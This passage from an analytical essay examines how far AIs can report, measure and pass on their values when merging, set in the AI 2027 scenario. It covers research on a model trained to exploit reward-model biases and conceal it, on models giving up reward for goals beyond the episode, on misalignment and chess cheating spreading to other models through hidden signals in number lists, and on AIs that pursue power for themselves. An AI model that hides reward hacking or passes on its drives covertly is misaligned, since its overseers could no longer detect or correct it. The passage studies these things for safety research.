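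But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, so the advantage seems to come from having a similar network, even if it isn't the same one. This supports the idea that AIs from a single line could interpret each other more easily than two merging rivals could.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped outsiders predict it better than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on models' privileged access to their own workings mixed. It cites a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched the probabilities they assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

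In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to a mind with many drives. They made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home or mentioning tidal pools at every opportunity. They then trained a single add-on, the introspection adapter, that made any of these variants describe its own habit. When they attached it to models that other researchers had given hidden habits, an automated investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method.

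Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model with 52 related habits. Its trainers had taught it to exploit the biases of reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, the model admitted to 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it. The first figure is weak evidence of what the model knew, because the model had been taught to hide the habits. The second is better evidence, but it still leaves out more than two-thirds of them. The model also never mentioned trying to get high scores, which was the aim behind all the habits.

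An AI in this position could bring a partial list of its habits to a merger without knowing what they were for. The list might also include habits it doesn't have, since the adapter often made models claim habits from the adapter's own training examples. But even very small adapters worked fairly well, and Shenoy and colleagues think this suggests that the models already held much of the information and only needed help expressing it. The adapters also worked better on larger models. Agent-4 is far larger and more capable than any of the models tested, and could run the training on itself.

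However, training meant to reveal an AI's drives could also change them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour. An AI could measure itself again and retrain, but its behaviour might keep changing with each round. It would also have to decide whether its final drives were the ones it had set out to report.

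### An experiment closer to Agent-4

Each of Plunkett's invented characters had five fixed preferences, and no decision required weighing one character's preferences against another's. Agent-4 is more like a model that has to satisfy all 100 characters with every choice, when nobody has written down their preferences.

The design would also miss if-else goals. Suppose a model gives some attribute a weight of 80 in the laboratory and −20 in front of graders. If researchers pooled equal numbers of choices from both settings, they would estimate a weight of roughly 30. They would then score a self-report of 30 as fully accurate, though the model uses that weight in neither setting.

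A better experiment would let the drives arise on their own. Researchers could train several copies of one model on different mixtures of long, varied tasks, rewarding only success. They would then look for the tendencies that had emerged and measure how each model trades one off against another. A dozen drives make 66 pairs, so measuring each pair in two settings would give 132 trade-off rates. Researchers don't yet know how consistent a model's preferences are, and some pairs may have no stable rate, so "it depends" and "I have no fixed preference" would have to count as possible correct answers from the model.

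In fresh conversations, each model would predict its own choices in conflicts it had not yet faced. Its predictions would need to be more accurate than those of the other copies and of an outsider with a full record of its behaviour. The researchers could also weaken one drive and see whether the model's report of that drive changed while its reports of other drives stayed the same. If they trained the model to report more accurately, they would then have to measure its behaviour again.

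The score should depend on what a successor would do with the answers. In the example of agents A and B, the best joint plan is Z when A's weight on research is above 0.3, and Y when it is below. If A's true weight is 0.8 and it reports 0.4, the successor still correctly picks Z despite the large error. A much smaller error, such as reporting 0.25 when the true weight is 0.35, would lead the successor to pick Y when Z is better.

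## How consistent the preferences of current models are

If an AI's choice between research and approval changes whenever someone rewords the question, the AI has no definite trade-off rates to report accurately or put into a weighted sum. Researchers disagree about whether today's language models have stable preferences, partly because they question the models in different ways.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

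In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that current models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to get a probability for each pair. A model that picks the kayak in 7 out of 10 answers, for example, has a 70% probability of preferring it.

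They then looked for a utility function that would produce these probabilities. Their model treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the AI picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are one unit of combined noise apart, it is 84%. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the model's choices as closely as possible. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the program asks mainly about those whose utilities still look close together.

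Mazeika and colleagues used three main measures of coherence:

- Decisiveness is how far the model's choices are from 50–50, averaged over many pairs.
- Cyclicity is how often the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.
- Predictive accuracy is how often the fitted utilities predict the model's majority choice in pairs left out of the fitting.

Three measures of consistency improved as models became larger and did better on a general knowledge test. Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in under 1%. They also valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

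This looks very promising for a merger. If it holds for more capable AIs, a partner could estimate an AI's utilities from its answers, without having to find a tidy goal in its network.

### When the model can decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o showed this preference because it had no option to call the lives equal. They asked it to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, and it chose the neutral option every time. When they removed that option, it ranked the countries.

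GPT-4o may still have a preference. It may have learned in training to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that it might deny the ranking if asked outright. A forced choice can also be realistic, since a successor that can save only one of two groups has no neutral option. But if the ranking appears only when the model is forced to choose, it may be a weak tendency or an accident of the format, and it would be odd to build it into a successor as a firm exchange rate.

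Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first significantly changed their ratings for three of the six values.

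Mazeika and colleagues had tested for some of this by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the questions and relabelling the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. They also put the questions after long records of software work, and again found little change. In every test, though, the model still had to choose one of the options.

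When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret these order effects as the models' way of expressing indifference. Counting such pairs as 50–50 made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports this interpretation.

An agent that answers "A" every time may be indifferent between the two options, or its preferences may be incomplete, meaning it can't rank them. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent should then prefer the improved option, while an agent with incomplete preferences may still be unable to choose.

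### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a related test on newer models. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model's preferences are consistent, making an outcome better should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

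On average, the models passed in only 59.5% of cases, where each case compares all seven versions of one outcome with one alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing in 80.1% of cases when it could reason before answering. The models could identify the better version, picking it 97% of the time when they compared two directly. But they could prefer version five to version four and still choose version four more often against a third outcome.

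The test is strict because one small dip is enough to fail a model. The choices still followed a broad trend. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls explained about 93% of their variation. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes without showing that it cares about the improvement.

The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 90% of the time for outcomes about life and species but only 10% for religion. Simple noise could still produce this gap, although Ajayi and colleagues argue that it would have affected all subjects equally. If a model's preferences among the seven religious outcomes are weak, the same amount of noise will put them in the wrong order much more often. However, the researchers had turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers, so much of this "noise"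 was probably a repeatable reaction to wording.

The results also don't show consistency rising steadily with size:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. This is mildly encouraging for an AI like Agent-4, which can think about its choices for as long as it likes. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

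### When models have to do what they choose

A preference that shows up only in a questionnaire might make little difference to what an AI does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. The tasks included answering Quora questions and doing work from 44 occupations.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of questions (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the occupational work, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models, because they think a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues would call much of the same behaviour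 indifference. So the trend with capability depends partly on what counts as a preference.

Wang and colleagues also found preferences that look rather like Agent-4's drives. Most models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Almost all preferred questions based on the subjects models choose when they can write about anything, which are usually contemplative. Companies had no obvious reason to train models to dislike tedious work, since customers want AIs to do it.

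When the models had free time and some software tools, they behaved less alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These sessions lasted at most ten turns, and in the occupational tasks Wang and colleagues stopped the models after 300 tokens, about a page of text. The experiments therefore show which work the models choose to start, but not whether they would still act on the same preferences days later.

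The available evidence on longer tasks does not strongly support stable preferences. Slama and colleagues measured five models' preferences between entities in two ways and got highly consistent results. The models' donation advice followed these preferences, and they refused more often to recommend donations to entities they liked less. On a question-answering test, two models did slightly better when the work benefited an entity they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no significant difference. On complex tasks where the models acted as agents, there was no sign that the preferences mattered.

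### Stated values and actual trade-offs

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated values with their choices. The researchers asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

The correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on which answers were allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, it was about 0.2. When the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, it rose to about 0.7, because only the model's clearer preferences still counted. But when models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, many had correlations close to zero or negative. Some models chose a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking.

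Researchers who want a ranking tend to leave out answers of "depends", as Mahajan and colleagues did. For a merger, though, "depends" may be the most informative answer, because it suggests that the model has no fixed rate at which it trades one value for the other. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently did so for Claude models.

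*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-offs that four models actually made in medical decisions. The models read descriptions of patients and chose whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability of the illness. The researchers then worked out which penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the choices.

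For example, suppose the penalty is 4 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model defers. If the penalty for deferring is 0.8 instead, the model diagnoses the illness.

The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, depending on the model, while the costs the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions, but a model that could accurately report its own trade-offs should have come much closer.

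The models' trade-offs also changed when Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate to the description of the patient. The models became more consistent within this new set-up, with the inferred trade-offs matching 85% to 100% of their decisions, but they now acted as if deferring were worse than before. The estimate contained no new facts about the patient, so it gave the models no reason to change their trade-offs.

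### Do models want anything beyond the task?

In all these experiments, someone else gives the model its options. An AI has its own reasons to merge only if it also cares what happens after its task is over. 1a3orn doubts that today's models do. Another commenter disputed this, citing ablation experiments on o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had helped run.

The researchers ran ablations, changing or removing one part of the experiment at a time, to check whether the models behaved as they did because they were just following instructions or were confused about their situation. According to the commenter, neither was enough to explain the results, and a full explanation had to include preferences about what happens beyond the current episode. The commenter added that in further experiments models would even give up reward within the episode.

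This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it tests the rival explanations. But a preference that appears in one kind of test may be if-else, active only when the situation draws the model's attention to certain consequences. 1a3orn's evidence is about what models do in ordinary use, so both could be right. The commenter also thinks it makes more sense to ask what a model wants in a particular context than what it wants in general.

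Other evidence suggests that any such aims are weak at present. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. An AI that badly wanted something beyond its task should work harder to get it. But harder work would not by itself show what the AI wanted, because an AI that wants reward and one that wants to do the task well may behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for telling them apart.

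The two sides disagree more about future models. The commenter expects models to learn longer-lasting tendencies as companies train them on tasks that take weeks. 1a3orn expects them to keep caring mainly about their instructions, because that makes them useful.

### How averaging hides an if-else agent

A model's choices could come from a utility function with noise, a weighted compromise between several goals, or an if-else compromise, where the model follows different goals in different contexts. These are hard to tell apart if researchers pool choices from different contexts.

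Take an agent that cares only about research in the laboratory and only about approval in front of graders. As in the earlier examples, plan X scores 10 for research and 0 for approval, Y scores 0 and 10, and Z scores 6 and 6. Add a plan W, which scores 9 for each. Suppose researchers ask 70% of their questions in the laboratory and 30% in front of graders, and compare the agent with one that always gives research a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3:

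| Choice | If-else agent in the laboratory | If-else agent in front of graders | If-else agent, pooled | Weighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | Y | X in 70% of answers | X |
| X or Z | X | Z | X in 70% of answers | X |
| Z or Y | Z | Y | Z in 70% of answers | Z |
| X or W | X | W | X in 70% of answers | W |

In the first three rows, the if-else agent's majority choices are the same as the weighted agent's. These choices contain no cycle, and a utility function that ranks X above Z and Z above Y predicts them all. The other 30% of answers look like noise, although the agent answers consistently within each setting.

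The apparent preference for research comes entirely from the researchers' choice of questions. If they had asked 70% of the questions in front of graders, the pooled ranking would have been reversed. In a merger, whoever chose the test questions could therefore choose how much weight each of the AI's preferences received.

The weighted agent takes plan W because it is nearly the best plan for both goals. If all four plans are available, the if-else agent never takes it, since it picks X in the laboratory and Y in front of graders. Researchers could look for this difference by offering models good compromises in several contexts and analysing each context separately.

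*Utility Engineering* asked nearly all its questions in the same bare format, so it mostly avoided pooling different contexts. For the same reason, its main results can't show whether a model would make different trade-offs in the middle of a task.

### Which description fits best

Within one format, a utility function with noise describes current models' choices fairly well. The choices are mostly transitive, respond to quantities and are good predictors of other choices. A weighted compromise between goals would produce the same pattern, since a weighted sum of goals is itself a utility function.

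Both descriptions fit less well across contexts. The medical trade-offs shifted when the prompt included a probability, and the preferences that shaped donation advice had no detectable effect on agentic work. Many models also answer "depends" when allowed to. But models make trade-offs within a context, so a pure if-else compromise doesn't fit either.

Current models are probably best described as making weighted trade-offs, but with weights that change with the context. For a merger, this is closer to the if-else case, because no single set of weights describes the AI. It also fits Kokotajlo's suggestion that an AI's goals may be steady only within a familiar range of situations. Some of the variation is surely just a quirk of prompting, though, such as a habit of answering "A", which isn't a value that a successor should inherit.

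### What this means for a merger

If preferences become more consistent as AIs become more capable, the simple weighted merger becomes more realistic. Each side could estimate the other's utilities from many of its choices and check the estimates on new ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more similar to one another, and they suspect this is because the models learn from much the same data. AIs with similar utilities might have less to bargain over.

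But two AIs that give similar answers can still want conflicting things, for example if each wants power for itself. Many of the outcomes in the experiment are about "you", the model answering the question, so the designers would have to replace "you" with each AI's name before adding the utilities together.

More consistent AIs might also be less willing to merge. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they felt about futures in which their preferences had reversed, and larger models disliked the reversals more, especially when the preference was strong. An AI like that might accept a successor that gave its values a definite weight, but object if it had to revise those values first.

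If the AIs' preferences continue to depend on context, they could still merge, but they would have to agree on which contexts count. They could give the successor separate value weights for each context and a rule for new ones. They could also save both parents and let them settle their trade-offs later, though the outcome might depend on the context in which they do so. A treaty or a division of resources would require less agreement, since each AI could keep its changing weights and apply them only to its own share.

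An AI would want to test its partner's consistency on choices like those their successor will face. Those are also the choices least like anything the partner did in training, so consistency in familiar choices wouldn't be enough.

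## Whether values can be passed on without being stated

An AI's preferences need to be measured only if its successor needs a description of them. An apprentice who works next to a carpenter can pick up her habits, including some she has never noticed. If AIs can pass on their values in a similar way, Agent-4 could give its drives to a successor without knowing what they are. Gatlen's point that a model's values are fused with its architecture would then matter less, because nobody would have to separate the two.

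Companies already copy traits through training text to some extent. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a common way to give a model its personality, in which researchers show it a description of a helpful and honest assistant, have it write a lot of text in that role, and then train it on the text without the description. Afterwards the model behaves as if the description were always in front of it. But this method requires a written description, and Agent-4 has none to start from.

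### Why AIs might find it easier than humans do

Humans who align an AI are usually trying to give it a goal that training would not produce by itself. An AI that wants a successor with the same goal as its own may have an easier job, because training has already produced that goal at least once. Lifland mentioned this in the August 2026 AXRP interview as one of several proposed reasons why AIs might align their successors more easily than humans can.

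Similar training may also lead to similar goals. Filan, the host, suggested that the goals a neural network learns might look random to humans but still fall within a narrow range. If so, an AI that trained the same kind of network again would get much the same goals. Lifland's stronger version of this idea is that new AIs might acquire the convergent goals anyway.

Filan's objection to that idea applies to any exact copy, because Agent-4's drive for power would become a drive for Agent-5's own power. The same goes for a drive to survive or to win approval. A drive to see good research done is different, because it doesn't matter who does the research. Agent-4 seems to have drives of both kinds, so an exact copy would help it with some of them and compete with it over others.

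If both parent AIs copied their drives for power into their merged successor, Consensus-1, it would want power for itself, and neither parent would benefit. To prevent this, each parent would have to replace "me" with its own name, which requires knowing which of its drives refer to "me".

Lifland also mentioned gradual change. Someone who became slightly cleverer every week could check each time that they still wanted the same things, which seems easier than checking a stranger. Filan replied that developers usually train a bigger model from scratch, although they could perhaps widen or deepen an existing network so that the old one survives inside it. Small changes can also add up. If each check misses a 1% loss in a drive's strength, the drive could fall to about 37% of its original strength after a hundred steps.

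Lifland was unsure how similar the goals of AIs from different companies would be, and thought their ability to cooperate would depend on that similarity.

### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

The best evidence that an AI can pass on a trait without describing it comes from experiments on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reference to owls from the lists, then trained another copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student also came to prefer owls. In other experiments, students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

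The effect can be large. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a range of animals. With the model's usual system prompt and the setting that worked best for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when asked for its favourite animal, up from about 9% before training.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a calculation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. It requires both models to start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ, which is a long list of numbers. Let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs on the unrelated task responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.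 One step of training to close this gap changes the student's weights by

s = η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply each number in s by the matching number in Δ and add up the results:

s · Δ = η |JΔ|².

A squared length is never negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. It moves the student partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's training affected the unrelated outputs at all. Since Δ contains everything the teacher learned, the student can pick up the trait along with the numbers. But the result applies to Δ as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will be passed on. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the two models isn't Δ, and even this guarantee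 doesn't hold.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a simple case. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and has some spare outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it ends up recognising digits much better than chance. The transfer improves with more spare outputs. Noise works better than real images, and Li and colleagues think this is because it activates a wider range of the network.

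Language models seem to pass on a trait mainly as a single direction in their activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how telling a teacher model that it loved an animal shifted its activations. Training a student model on numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. In one model, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never transferred. Adding the matching direction to that model's activations directly didn't make it prefer those animals either.

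### What gets through

A liking for owls is much simpler than Agent-4's drives. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transmit more complicated traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The teacher answered in French for 95.5% of the female names. Students that had seen only its number lists did so for 23.5% of the female names, and never for male names or prompts without a name.

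In another experiment, the researchers altered a teacher's activations to make it cheat at chess. Cheating included, for example, overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game. Its students, again trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The French experiment matters most for messy values, because the habit is an if-else rule. The habit passed from one model to another at about a quarter of its original strength, while the cheating kept more than half of its strength. If an AI's drives weaken by different amounts, its successor will have all of them but in the wrong balance. Suppose agent A, from the earlier examples, gives research a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, and its successor gets only a quarter of the drive for research but all of the drive for approval. The successor then weighs the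 two equally, so it chooses plan Z where A would have chosen X.

A copied trait may also appear only in certain settings. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the wolf-loving models' number lists, mentions of wolves fell from 50% to 13%. Copying had turned a general liking for wolves into one that depended mostly on that instruction.

They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and concluded that it was an artefact of the add-on. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small model while training all the weights, so the add-on isn't essential. But the strength of the effect depends on training details unrelated to how much the teacher favours wolves.

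A model trained to copy another picks up its flaws along with its values. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teacher models misaligned by training them on bad answers to one type of request, such as requests for advice, then used them to train student models on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, most strongly on the type of request their teacher had been trained to answer badly. This happened even when the students wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied the probability of each word.

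A copy of Agent-4 would therefore probably inherit its conflicts. Agent-4 had a good reason to give Agent-5 one new goal instead of copying its own.

Inherited traits may not last, either. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers to almost any single type of request removed most of the misalignment. A successor that learned from one parent and then the other might keep little of what it learned from the first.

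### When the two models start differently

Subliminal learning is much weaker between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model on text from another Qwen model that was good at counting letters, and its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's text scored 9.5%, about the same as before.

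*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is essential. On this view, the teacher turns its preference into numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure can reverse the process.

Tang and colleagues found that some transfer survives without a shared start. They trained many students on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students that had learned from ordinary models. These are the results when the teacher, the student or both belonged to Pythia, a family of small open models:

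| What the teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, but the same design | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

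The gains are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, and they exclude students that failed to beat the controls. Most students that didn't share a starting point with the teacher failed to beat them.

Transfer was easier when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this seems to have come from the probabilities of the animal names. When Tang and colleagues left these out of a similar test, transfer dropped sharply, and transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished. Transfer through the names' probabilities is closer to ordinary teaching than to a hidden signal, but a parent that openly wants to pass on its values has no reason to hide them.

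### Averaging two networks

Two parents could also combine their networks directly. If both networks have the same layout, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the parents can build a child by averaging every pair. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues did this with copies of one model that they had trained further on different rewards, and called the results rewarded soups. By changing the proportions in the average, they could shift the combined model from favouring one reward towards favouring the other.

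Averaging works only if the matching weights do matching jobs. Take a tiny network with two internal units. In parent A, unit 1 detects research and unit 2 detects approval, and the network scores a plan by adding 0.8 times unit 1 to 0.2 times unit 2. As before, plan X scores 10 for research and 0 for approval, plan Y scores 0 and 10, and plan Z scores 6 for each. The table shows what happens when A merges with three different partners:

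| Research and approval weights of A | Weights of the partner | Order of the partner's units | Weights of the child | Child's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Same as A's | 0.5 and 0.5 | Z |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | Reversed | 0.5 and 0.5 | Z |
| 8 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Same as A's | 4.1 and 1.4 | X |

In the top row, averaging produces a sensible compromise. In the middle row, the parents have identical values and both prefer X, but their child chooses Z. Each of the child's units is half research detector and half approval detector, so the child can't tell research from approval. In a large network, averaging mismatched units like this usually ruins the child's abilities as well as its values. Reordering one parent's units would fix this tiny case, but two networks with different architectures may have no matching units.

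In the bottom row, A behaves exactly as before, but its internal numbers are ten times larger, and the child now sides with A. A weighted sum has the same problem with units, but here nobody negotiated the units and neither parent's behaviour reveals them.

Networks with a recent common ancestor are more likely to have matching parts. Blank and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. A trait's direction in one version helped that version predict what the other wrote when the other had the trait. This was much less reliable between OLMo and Qwen, and OLMo's directions made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

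### What two parents would get

If the networks don't match, the successor could still learn by imitating both parents. But it would copy their choices, and a good compromise may be one that neither parent would choose. Suppose a research-heavy parent always picks plan X and an approval-heavy parent always picks plan Y. A successor that learns equally from both might pick each plan half the time, which gives each parent an average of 5. Plan Z would give both parents 6, but the successor has never seen anyone choose it.

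If the successor can tell which parent an example came from, it might learn to follow each parent in the situations where that parent supplied the examples. Whoever chose those situations would then decide much of how the parents' values are combined.

Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal influence. Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction. In one comparison, the smallest model passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. A parent whose traits spread easily could get more than its agreed share of influence, and the other parent might notice only after they had built the successor.

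Copying also gives the parents no written statement of values to check. DeepCent-2 can read a treaty clause by clause, but it could look through a million lists of numbers from Agent-5 without finding the habit of cheating they pass on. It would have to test the finished successor, and the French experiment suggests that a test could miss a lot, because the students gave no French answers until a female name appeared.

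DeepCent-2 could reduce this danger of hidden copying by insisting that the successor start from weights unrelated to Agent-5's, but that would also make it harder for Agent-5 to pass on anything it couldn't describe.

### How much common ancestry could help

The two AIs in AI 2027 share an ancestor, Agent-2. China steals its weights in February 2027, and by August DeepCent has trained the stolen model further. Merging two descendants of Agent-2 at that point by copying or averaging would have had a reasonable chance of working, because their internal parts would probably still have matched.

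This advantage doesn't last. China now has to train its own models, and OpenBrain has given Agent-3 a new kind of memory and internal reasoning. Agent-5's architecture is different enough that Kokotajlo and colleagues call it arguably a completely new paradigm. But Agent-4 builds Agent-5 from its own weights, so some copying might still work within the American line. For copying between American and Chinese models, the results for unrelated models are probably the better guide by 2029.

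Both sides may still have similar drives because both descend from Agent-2, which had already trained on video games, coding and research before it was stolen. They would then have fewer differences to reconcile about what makes good research. But if each inherited a drive for its own power, that similarity would put them in competition.

They could also use Agent-2 as an intermediary. OpenBrain keeps it running to monitor its newer AIs, and China could easily have kept the stolen file. Each AI could train a copy of Agent-2 to make the same choices it would make itself, and the two sides could then average the copies. Neither would have to write down its values, and both could test the result. But Agent-2 is much less capable than either AI. If some of their drives depend on ideas that only a superintelligence can understand, Agent-2 could learn at best a crude version of those drives.
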